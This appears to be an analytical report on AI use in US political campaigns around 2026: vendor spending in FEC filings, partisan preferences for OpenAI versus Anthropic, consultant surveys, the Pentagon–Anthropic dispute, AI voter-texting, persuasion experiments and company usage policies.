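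In research, too, spending can be a poor measure of how much a group uses AI. American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic group that investigates Republican candidates, used AI to vet about 250 of them, The Decoder reports. An AI system can read years of speeches, votes and news stories about each candidate for a small part of what researchers' time would cost. American Bridge may have spent more than that, for instance on building its own system, but the number of candidates is not enough to estimate its spending.

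A large texting bill can also overstate how much a campaign uses AI, even when the product has a good AI feature. A campaign that texts a million people and has the AI answer a few hundred of them would generally pay much more than one that texts 50,000 people and has long automated conversations with many of them. In 2024, Democrats said they were mainly using AI to find and motivate voters and to deal with deceptive content, according to Fortune (2024). That fits their spending on texting, but it doesn't show how many of the texts involved AI.

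### State campaigns and the Uber-backed committee

In state races, Daisychain received the most overall, while OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude led among general-purpose tools. 葉 gives no dollar total for these races, only the tenfold rise between 2024 and 2026.

A tenfold increase can be small in dollars if the starting point is low. A rise from $20,000 to $200,000 would be tenfold, and one large texting contract could account for most of it. Also, 36 states elected governors in 2026 and only 11 did in 2024, so total spending would have risen even if each big campaign had used AI no more than before. The election calendar probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but it makes "ten times" a poor estimate of how much the typical state campaign's use of AI grew.

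State figures are also less reliable because each state sets its own rules on which payments a campaign must list and when. A subscription listed in one state's filings might be too small to appear in another's, and an analyst has to combine records from many agencies. The Dallas Express, which looked at both federal and state filings, found that some payments for AI tools were small enough to suggest early adoption.

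A More Affordable California, the Uber-backed committee, paid Prompt.io more than $1 million, which does not fit easily into either count. The payment is more than two and a half times the $375,000 that 葉 gives for Prompt.io in 2026, so it cannot be part of that figure. Judging by its name, the committee appears to work on state politics. If so, it would normally report to California's authorities, and the payment would be outside the $17 million. But 葉 ranks Daisychain first at the state level, which would be surprising if the state count included a payment of this size to Prompt.io. Perhaps that count covers only candidates.

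The committee may instead report to the FEC, and the $375,000 may cover only payments by candidates and parties. In that case, Prompt.io's receipts from federal committees rose to about $1.4 million in 2026, nearly three times the 2022 figure, instead of falling. It is safest to leave the payment out of both totals until someone finds the original entry.

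## Do Republicans prefer OpenAI and Democrats Anthropic?

There is fairly good evidence that Democrats lean towards Anthropic, though it rests on small numbers of customers. The evidence that Republicans lean towards OpenAI is weak, because they have only a slight lead among OpenAI's customers in the filings, and two surveys of people who work on campaigns gave conflicting results on which party uses ChatGPT more.

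### Who paid OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Of the 80 or more federal campaigns and committees that have paid OpenAI since 2024, slightly more were Republican than Democratic. The Washington Post's count for the current cycle includes around 30 PACs and parties as well as candidates. According to Slashdot, the Post put the Republican National Committee's payments at roughly $9,700, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's $50,000. Other Republican customers included Representative Mike Lawler of New York and both of Louisiana's senators, John Kennedy and Bill Cassidy. Among the Democrats, 葉 names Representatives Ro Khanna and Ted Lieu of California.

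At least 65 candidates and committees paid Anthropic in 2026, with about two Democrats for every Republican, but the largest customer among them was the campaign of Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. Other customers included Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, and Seth Bodnar, who ran for the Senate in Montana as an independent.

Only about 12 percent of customers paid both companies. If that is a share of all customers, counting each once, about 16 of roughly 130 paid both. The small overlap may not reflect brand loyalty, because a small campaign has little reason to buy two products that do much the same job. If it did buy both, the cheaper subscription might stay below the $200 threshold and not appear in its reports.

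xAI received about $5,000, mainly from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2024 presidential campaign and from Republicans such as Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky. 葉 describes its customers as almost entirely Republican, which is a stretch for Kennedy, who ran first as a Democrat and then as an independent before he endorsed Trump. The true number of Grok users is probably higher. Paid accounts on X, Musk's social network, include Grok, and a campaign with such an account would report a payment to X.

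### Could the gaps be chance?

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's 65 customers include twice as many Democrats as Republicans, or about 43 to 22. If each customer were equally likely to belong to either party, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1 time in 100.

The OpenAI figures are very different. 葉 gives no exact split, but "slightly more" Republicans could mean 42 Republicans and 38 Democrats. If you toss 80 coins, the split will be at least that uneven about 74% of the time, so a lead of this size is no evidence of a preference. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least about 50 of the 80 customers were Republicans, which would be much more than a slight lead.

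The Anthropic result is less secure than "1 in 100" sounds, partly because "about two to one" is a rounded figure. If the real split was 41 to 24, chance would produce a gap that large about 1 time in 20. Removing a few independents such as Bodnar matters less, since chance would produce a split as uneven as 40 Democrats to 20 Republicans only about 1 time in 70.

The coin-toss comparison also assumes that each campaign decided for itself, which is often untrue. Campaigns share consultants, and a consultant who likes Claude may set it up for every client. If ten of the 43 Democratic customers had followed the same consultant's advice, they would count as one decision, and the split would be 34 to 22. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 7.

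Missing subscriptions below the $200 threshold also weaken the comparison. Just 21 unlisted Republican customers, spending at most $4,200 in total, would give Anthropic as many Republican customers as Democratic ones. Democrats presumably have unlisted subscriptions too, so counting them all probably wouldn't close the gap, but the filings aren't complete enough to rule that out.

### How many committees does each party have?

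An even split is the right baseline only if the two parties have equal numbers of committees that might buy a chatbot. The party that does not hold the White House, which in 2026 was the Democrats, tends to field more candidates in a midterm election. If Democrats made up 60 percent of the potential buyers and both parties were equally likely to choose Claude, an average of 39 of Anthropic's 65 customers would be Democratic, and the number would be 43 or more by chance about 1 time in 5.

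If Republicans are again assumed to be 40 percent of potential buyers, they should make up about 32 of OpenAI's 80 customers. Chance alone would produce 42 or more less than 2 percent of the time. Under this assumption, the evidence that Republicans prefer OpenAI would be stronger than the evidence that Democrats prefer Anthropic.

Each party's share of potential buyers is unknown, and it depends on more than the number of candidates. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 64 percent of Republican consultants use AI daily, against 49 percent of Democrats. The Guardian may also have already allowed for the number of committees. Its wording can mean that Anthropic had twice as many Democratic customers as Republican ones, or that a Democratic committee was twice as likely as a Republican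 one to be a customer.

Comparing the two companies avoids most of this problem, because a larger pool of Democratic committees would raise the Democratic share of both companies' customers. In the example, Democrats make up 66 percent of Anthropic's customers and 47.5 percent of OpenAI's. If party had nothing to do with the choice of company, a gap that large would arise about 1 time in 40. The filings are therefore evidence that Anthropic's customers are more Democratic than OpenAI's, but weaker evidence about either company alone.

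Even this comparison mixes two periods, since the OpenAI count begins in 2024 and the Anthropic count covers 2026. The share of AAPC members using Claude rose from 10 percent in spring 2025 to 42 percent in March 2026, while ChatGPT's share stayed at about three-quarters, so most of Anthropic's customers are recent. If many Democratic campaigns bought their first chatbot in 2026, Claude would have gained more Democrats because it had become popular by then. The published figures do not include a count of OpenAI's customers by party for 2026 alone, which would show whether the difference in periods matters.

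### Two surveys of campaign professionals

Surveys can include people whose AI use doesn't appear in FEC filings, such as consultants and users of free versions. The AAPC survey ran from 7 to 15 March 2026, and Anchor Change and three other newsletter writers surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May. The table gives the percentage in each party who used each product.

| Product | AAPC, Democrats | AAPC, Republicans | Anchor Change, Democrats | Anchor Change, Republicans |
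|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% | 43% | 74% |
| Claude | 45% | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| Gemini | 48% | 56% | Not given | Not given |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16% | 33% | Not given | Not given |
| Grok | 5% | 25% | 4% | 45% |

Democrats were more likely to use Claude in both surveys, and Republicans were far more likely to use Grok. ChatGPT use was 10 points higher among Democrats in March but 31 points higher among Republicans in May.

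The partisan gaps in ChatGPT and Claude use in the AAPC survey could be due to chance. The survey included about 96 members of each party, and with groups of that size, a gap in the use of a popular product needs to be around 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Both gaps are smaller than that. Republicans were even slightly more likely than Democrats to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by 22 percent to 19 percent.

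The Anchor Change survey found wider gaps between the parties but covered fewer people. Its percentages fit a sample of about 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans, of whom 12 Democrats and 23 Republicans would have used ChatGPT. A gap like that would occur by chance about 1 time in 30. This is the best evidence that Republicans prefer OpenAI, but the respondents were volunteers and may not be typical of their party's staff.

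The change from March to May does not show that Democrats were abandoning ChatGPT, because the two surveys reached different groups of people. In March, AAPC surveyed its own members, more than half of whom owned or were partners in their firms. Detecting a real change would require surveying the same people, or similar ones, both times.

Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* makes it sound as if respondents to the May survey relied on a single product more than they did. It calls Claude the "model of choice" of 82 percent of Democrats, but Anchor Change, which helped run the survey, gives 82 percent as the share who use it. Since 43 percent of Democrats used ChatGPT, at least 25 percent must have used both. Among Republicans, at least 32 percent used both, and a majority used Claude.

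The evidence that Democrats prefer Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that Republicans prefer OpenAI. Democrats lead on Claude in the filings and in both surveys. None of these three results is conclusive, but they agree and come from different groups of people. Republicans have a clear lead on ChatGPT only in the smaller survey. The larger survey found the opposite, and the filings are close to even.

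### Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration

葉 suggests the difference may be connected to Anthropic's alleged liberal leaning and its past conflicts with the Trump administration. The main conflict was over the military's use of Claude.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the US. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop its restrictions.

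Anthropic did not drop them, and President Trump banned the government from using its products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and accused it of "a master class in arrogance". The label bars the military from using Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

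The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

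The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September, a few days before the Guardian published its analysis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because Anthropic supported more AI regulation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

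The label does not stop a campaign from subscribing to Claude, and Cotton's payments show that Republicans could be customers. But the label might deter a consulting firm that also works for the Pentagon. The law firm Taft reports in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* that Anthropic thinks the label should cover only work on defence contracts, but that it was unclear how officials would apply this in practice.

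### Did politics drive the choice?

Republican campaigns could have found reasons to avoid Claude even before the ban. Krugman writes in *The Plot Against Intelligence, Human and Artificial* that David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had accused Anthropic of supporting "woke AI". In October 2025, Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who also wrote the Guardian analysis together, noted in *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* that the administration was using executive orders and its power as a buyer to push AI companies away from "woke" values. They expected one party to do most of the campaigning with AI, but the filings show customers from both parties, which differed somewhat in the brands they chose.

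Democrats had a reason to sympathise with Anthropic after February. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia told NOTUS that the administration's actions were "absolutely" an opening to argue that big technology companies should not trust Republicans. The rivalry between super PACs linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic may have strengthened the impression that each company favoured a party. Katie Harbath, who runs Anchor Change, told Campaigns & Elections that the Pentagon dispute might be one factor in the split. The article adds that Anthropic's image as an advocate of AI safety may suit Democrats, who have been more cautious about AI.

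Public opinion does not fit this explanation very well. In May 2026, almost three months after the ban, Axios (2026) published its yearly poll on the reputations of 100 well-known companies. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The ban therefore does not seem to have turned Republicans in general against Anthropic. Campaign staff follow politics more closely than most voters do, so they may have reacted differently. But it is possible that some Democrats chose Claude because they had come to dislike OpenAI, and that Hegseth had little influence on their choice.

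The survey dates also cast doubt on whether the ban caused the gap. AAPC began interviewing its members eight days after the ban, and Claude use was already 11 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. If that gap was real, either many consultants had switched within days or most of the gap existed before the ban. The earlier stages of the dispute, or the "woke AI" accusation, might still have contributed.

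Every itemized payment has a date, so the filings could provide a better test by comparing the Democratic share of Anthropic's new customers before and after 27 February. If the share was already two-thirds in January, the ban did not cause it. The political explanation would look much stronger if the share jumped in March, though the $200 threshold would make small subscriptions harder to date. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

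### Products and office habits

The parties also use AI for different work, which could lead them to different products even if they dislike neither company. Anchor Change reports that in the May survey, 61 percent of Republicans but only 25 percent of Democrats used AI to make images, video or audio, while 68 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans used it for research. When the 2026 cycle began in January 2025, ChatGPT could generate images and Claude could not. A campaign that wanted one subscription for both text and images therefore had a practical reason to choose ChatGPT, and more Republican campaigns would have been in that position.

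This explanation has some support, but it fits poorly with the AAPC survey, in which Republicans were less likely than Democrats to use ChatGPT. If it were correct, Republicans should also lead more clearly among OpenAI's paying customers than they do in the filings, unless campaigns left most of their image-making to consultants.

Habit may matter as much as politics. AAPC found a 17-point Republican lead for Microsoft Copilot, larger than either party's lead on ChatGPT or Claude in that survey. Few people think of Copilot as a conservative product, so a more likely reason is that more Republican firms use Microsoft's office software, which Copilot works with. If that explains the 17-point gap, the 11-point gap for Claude does not need a political cause either. Campaigns are also likely to buy what their consultants and new staff already know how to use.

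*The Politics of AI*, a study based on survey data from American workers, found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more. The study measured how much people use AI, not which company they choose, but jobs could also explain part of the party difference in Claude use if, for instance, Democratic campaigns employ more programmers or data analysts and those staff prefer Claude.

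### The Democratic National Committee's rule

The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using either ChatGPT or Claude, but lets them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that the committee allowed Gemini because it works well with existing tools, and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under the new policy. This suggests that Democrats don't choose Anthropic simply out of sympathy.

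The rule covers only the committee's own staff, not Democratic candidates, so it does not contradict the finding that more of them paid for Claude. But the totals are so small that one organisation can change them substantially. If the Democratic National Committee had bought as much ChatGPT as its Republican counterpart, it would have added almost $10,000 to OpenAI's receipts from Democrats, about a fifth of what the company received from everyone.

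Gemini isn't mainly a Democratic product, despite the Democratic National Committee's rule. In the AAPC survey, 56 percent of Republicans used it, compared with 48 percent of Democrats. It was the second most popular chatbot overall, used by 51 percent of members, ahead of Claude. The filings don't show how many campaigns in either party use Gemini, because it comes bundled with Google's office software, so comparing OpenAI with Anthropic leaves out a product that more consultants use than Claude. If every Democratic campaign copied the committee's rule, Democrats would disappear from OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer lists, even if their staff used AI as much as before.

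## What do campaigns do with the tools, and do they work?

Campaign staff use AI mostly for drafting, research and other office work, and much less often to talk to voters. It very probably saves them time, but there is little evidence on whether it wins votes. In experiments, chatbots have changed people's political views and persuaded them to sign petitions, but the researchers paid people to take part. Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of AI texting in a real election.

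### How many campaign professionals use AI

In March 2026, 57 percent of the 213 consultants in the AAPC survey used AI for work at least once a day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Daily use rose by about 20 points in both parties, from 44 to 64 percent among Republicans and from 28 to 49 percent among Democrats. The Democratic rate in 2026 was slightly higher than the Republican rate in 2025.

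Part of the rise may come from a change in who answered. The AAPC Foundation (2025) surveyed 200 people, including 61 lapsed members, while the 2026 survey covered only members. If lapsed members were half as likely as the other respondents to use AI daily, then about 40 percent of the others used it daily in 2025, and the real rise was 17 points instead of 23. That would still be too large to explain by chance.

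In Anchor Change's May survey, 87 percent of respondents used AI at least several times a week, compared with 83 percent in the AAPC survey. Anchor Change's survey was too small for the four-point difference to mean anything. Daily use was 63 percent in the Anchor Change survey and 57 percent in the AAPC survey. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step* wrongly gives the 87 percent as daily use, which makes the two surveys seem to disagree.

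This change has been fast. In late 2024, the 20 consultants, vendors and others whom Jackson and Harper interviewed for *Promise and Peril* (2025) described the use of generative AI in politics as still in its early stages.

Campaigns spend the most on one of the least common uses of AI. Texting companies received most of the money that can be traced in the filings, but only 18 percent of Anchor Change's respondents used AI for chatbots or automated replies to voters. 65 percent used it for research, 64 percent for monitoring the news and 59 percent for drafting. Only 11 percent of AAPC members described AI as a core part of their firms' services to clients.

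In the AAPC survey, 35 percent of consultants called AI very effective in improving their work, and another 50 percent called it somewhat effective. But they were judging their own work, and a consultant who finishes a script in half the time may be pleased even if the script is no better.

### Drafting and research

To draft a fundraising email, a staff member can give a chatbot the facts, the deadline and a few of the candidate's earlier emails, then edit the result. Staff can draft speeches and video scripts in much the same way. The uses AAPC members valued most were closer to ordinary office work. Thirty-eight percent chose drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents, and 37 percent chose summarising or analysing large amounts of text.

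Some campaigns also use information about each reader to tailor their messages. Government Technology describes a Democratic candidate for Congress who built an app with a friend, using large amounts of his own writing and speech. Tens of thousands of Democratic voters got messages tailored to their work, neighbourhood and voting history, each mentioning one of a handful of bills he planned to file. He had raised less money than his main rivals, so he could not easily have hired people to write that many messages.

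The tailoring may have added little. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI persuaded people to moderate their political views, but highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. If the same is true of campaign letters, the candidate could have sent everyone the same good letter with similar results.

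For opposition research, a campaign researcher gives the AI years of an opponent's votes, speeches and interviews and asks for a short summary of any changes of position or embarrassing remarks. The researcher then has to check each finding against the original source, because language models make mistakes and sometimes invent quotations.

Campaigns spend some of the time they save with AI on checking its output. More than 60 percent of AAPC members had run into problems with its accuracy or reliability. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* gives an example from 2024, when the consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate because of an endorsement that Donald Trump had not given. Models have improved a lot since then, but one such error in an attack advertisement could hurt a campaign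 more than the time saved on research helped it.

Donor research starts with a list of people and what the campaign can find out about them, such as their jobs and past donations. The software returns the people most likely to give, perhaps with an amount to ask for. A campaign can test this fairly easily by calling some people from the AI's list and some from its old one, then comparing the money raised. It has little reason to publish the result, because publishing it would help its opponents.

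AI can also organise what volunteers hear on doorsteps. The Democratic group Swing Left uses an app that combines notes from hundreds of conversations and picks out points for the campaign. Progressive developers are building a more automated version, according to Anchor Change. A canvasser records a voice memo, and an AI agent transcribes it, labels the issues the voter raised and prepares a follow-up text in the candidate's voice.

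Local campaigns use AI in similar ways, and some candidates restrict it. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* reports that Janeese Lewis George's campaign for mayor of Washington used it for tasks such as finding duplicate entries in data, but not for writing or making decisions. One of her rivals, Vincent Orange, had a phone line where an AI version of his voice answered questions. Aparna Raj, a council candidate, allowed only a translation tool.

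### Simulated voters

Some Republican campaigns use AI in place of opinion polls. Aaru, a company that tries to predict human behaviour, creates a group of AI agents meant to match the voters in a particular area. The campaign asks the agents about a candidate or an advertisement and adds up the answers. Campaign staff also load polling data and news stories into a similar product, MiroFish, and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters.

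Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it simulates an area's voters well and is much faster and cheaper than traditional polling. Customers can easily judge its speed and price, but its accuracy is harder to judge because a campaign that polls simulated voters instead of real ones has nothing to compare the answers with.

Simulating more voters does not solve this problem. An ordinary poll becomes more precise as it reaches more people because the random differences between them average out. But if a language model overstates how much farmers care about tariffs, it will probably do so for every simulated farmer, and the error will be as large with 10,000 farmers as with 100.

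A fair test would put the same questions to simulated voters and to a real sample, and record the simulated answers before the real ones came in. It would need many questions, including some about recent events the model could not have read about. Predicting one election correctly would prove little, since the winner is easy to predict in most House districts.

Simulated voters could still be useful even if they aren't very accurate. A campaign with 50 possible slogans might use them to drop the worst 40, then test the other 10 on real people. Using them to decide where to spend the last million dollars would be much riskier.

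### How AI texting works

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not support. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters before the November election, a decision he called probably the most complicated of the race. He had built his campaign around making people feel that he listened to them, and saw the chatbots as another way to do that.

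A campaign first chooses whom to text. In Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It targeted voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

The campaign then supplies the material for the answers. Clients of Convos, the company that Defend Our Courts hired, provide the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. CBS News reports that vendors take large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude and load them with approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. Vendors often call this "training" an AI, but they probably do not build a new model for each candidate.

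The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told WNYC that a person writes and sends the first message in almost all cases. Convos advises campaigns to keep that message short, with an introduction and a question. The Wisconsin message offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and identified the sender as a virtual assistant.

If the voter replies, the AI takes over and writes an answer based on the voter's message and the campaign's material. Convos says the answer arrives within 30 seconds and in any language. The exchange continues until the voter loses interest or asks the campaign to stop texting. Convos says its system can recognise such a request from context, even without a standard word such as "stop".

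Staff can't check every reply before it goes out without giving up most of the speed, because the AI can hold thousands of conversations in a day. They can approve the material beforehand and read a sample of conversations afterwards. Subtext and the AI company aKillion sell a similar product, which Subtext advertises as needing no "manual oversight". Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win provides texting to progressive groups, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. He told WNYC that the AI might give false information, or that a voter might lead it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

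A safer method is to have the AI suggest a reply and a volunteer decide whether to send it. That saves less time, but the volunteer would catch many of the worst mistakes.

The campaign also gets a record of what people wrote, and Convos reports the most common questions, concerns and frustrations to its clients. These summaries may help a candidate notice, for example, that many people are asking about a hospital closure. They cannot replace a poll, because very few people reply and those who do are unlikely to be typical. The vendors' own figures suggest that about one text in 100 leads to a conversation. KSL reports more than 10,000 conversations from texts to over 1 million voters in Wisconsin, and Vector Political's totals give a similar rate.

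Vector also told WNYC that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both of its figures could be right if it texted many people more than once, or if it did not count replies such as "wrong number" as conversations. Vector says about 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. That works out to between 0.5 and 2 percent of the people it contacts.

### What chatbots can do in experiments

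The best-known experiments on AI and voters appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in late 2025. The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested short chatbot conversations before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. In the candidate elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other, then measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions, according to AIhub.

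In the US experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters towards her about four times as much as a typical advertisement would, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. A typical political advertisement changes very few minds, so four times its effect can still be small. About a third of the chatbot's effect remained more than a month later. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

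The *Science* experiments were far larger, with about 77,000 people in the UK and 19 language models, but they tested views on political issues instead of candidates. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with claims presented as facts and evidence, many of which were inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better than people at changing minds about UK policies. The researchers paid their human persuaders well, offered prizes of up to £1,000 and gave the debaters weeks to prepare. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

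| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about that length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a campaign would not necessarily lose support if its chatbot got things wrong.

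When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign that texts people two weeks before an election would lose less of the effect than one that starts in the spring, which could lose most of it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI can get people to act, rather than only change their opinions. They asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, which required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

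The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

A campaign that wants donations or higher turnout should probably have its chatbot text supporters who have not yet acted. Defend Our Courts chose undecided voters instead. That makes sense if the aim is to change minds, but changing minds requires longer and more detailed conversations than many people will have by text.

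### From a paid survey to an unsolicited text

Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, but voters can ignore a campaign text. About 99 percent of the Wisconsin texts did not lead to a conversation. Apple has also made it easier to filter texts from unknown senders, so some voters may never see the first message.

If one in 25 of the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations had won Taylor a vote, she would have gained 400 votes from a million texts. KSL describes her margin of victory as large, so 400 votes could not have decided the election. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's effect depends on how many people see it as well as how persuasive it is. Doubling the number of people who reply would help a campaign as much as making each conversation twice as persuasive.

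The people who reply also differ from survey participants. Some are keen supporters, and others want to argue or waste the campaign's time. The experiments cannot show whether the AI would do better with them than with survey participants, because they chose to talk about the election, or worse, because their minds are already made up.

Texting is also a poor format for the long replies that made AI so persuasive. Few people want to read 294 words on their phone in reply to a short question. If a campaign keeps the messages brief, its chatbot may be about as persuasive as a very good volunteer. That would still be valuable, because no campaign has thousands of such volunteers ready to reply within 30 seconds.

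Northeastern University (2026) reports a study of the 2018 midterms in which ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points compared with a group that received none. That is 2,500 extra voters for every million people texted. If 60 percent of those voters supported the sender's candidate, the candidate's lead would grow by 500 votes, slightly more than the 400 from the imagined Wisconsin conversations. Much of the benefit of AI texting might therefore come from the first text, which needs no AI.

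The effect of ordinary texts may have shrunk since 2018. Jessica Alter, who chairs the Democratic-leaning nonprofit Tech for Campaigns, told WNYC that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She thinks texts can still raise turnout and that AI might help. But she thinks campaigns would do better to use AI to find new ways of reaching people than to try to save texting, which people already hate.

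The vendors are more optimistic, but their evidence is weak. Convos says some people are more willing to talk when they know they are texting an AI, but it calls this anecdotal. Defend Our Courts hired Convos and Taylor won, but she might well have won by the same margin without it. Counts of conversations show that people used the product but don't show whether it changed their votes.

To test the texts properly, a campaign could randomly split its list into three groups and send AI texts to one, ordinary texts to another and nothing to the third, then use public voting records to see who turned out. Comparing the first two groups would show what the AI added. Votes are secret, so finding out whether the texts changed anyone's choice would also require a survey, ideally one that did not mention the texts.

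Such a trial would need around 600,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 percentage points when about half of people vote, although using their past voting records could reduce that number. A typical House campaign does not have a list that long. A national party or a vendor with many clients could combine several races, but a vendor might not want to publish a disappointing result.

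### Time saved and votes gained

The savings in labour are easier to estimate. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin would have taken volunteers almost 1,700 hours, equivalent to more than 40 people working full-time for a week. Some of them would have had to be available late in the evening. Experienced volunteers can handle several conversations at once, so the true saving was probably smaller, but the work could still have been far more than a small campaign could otherwise manage.

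AI could also reduce the cost of each vote. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) combined two survey experiments with a simulation of how many voters a campaign could get to talk to a chatbot. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for the usual methods. At those prices, the $150,000 that Abdul El-Sayed's campaign paid Daisychain would persuade about 2,000 to 3,100 voters through chatbots, or 1,500 by the usual methods. But the estimate is not specific to texting, and the researchers found that campaigns could expand the usual methods much more easily. A campaign with $10 million could not buy 60 times as many chatbot conversations, because it would run out of people willing to have them.

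Whether the time AI saves turns into votes depends on how the campaign uses it. Research has for years generally found that personal contact, especially face-to-face canvassing, works best for getting people to vote. AI could therefore win votes, even if its messages persuade nobody, when volunteers who no longer have to answer texts knock on doors instead, but it could lose votes if they stay at home because the campaign has nothing else for them to do.

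## May campaigns use these products, and must they tell voters?

Campaigns may use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for ordinary office work, but OpenAI does not let them use ChatGPT to produce emails, texts or advertisements in bulk. No general federal rule requires campaigns to tell voters that they have used AI. More than 30 states regulate AI in campaign advertisements, and most require a label, but these laws do not cover staff's internal use of chatbots.

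### What the four companies allow

The companies' own policies differ widely. xAI's current policy uses the company's new name, SpaceXSI.

| Company | Campaign uses allowed | Uses forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal memos, research summaries, data analysis, coding; speeches and talking points that a person will deliver | Campaign emails, texts, posts and advertisements at scale; deciding which voter or donor gets which message; chatbots that talk to voters |
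| Anthropic | Campaign content in general, if it is not deceptive | Mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin; undisclosed synthetic media of candidates; false information about candidates or voting; hidden sponsors |
| Google | No specific limit on campaign work | Deceptive claims about democratic processes; deceptive impersonation; claiming that a person alone made AI content, in order to deceive |
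| xAI (SpaceXSI) | Any use that is lawful, safe and harmless and respects the company's guardrails | Breaking the law, harming people, getting round the guardrails |

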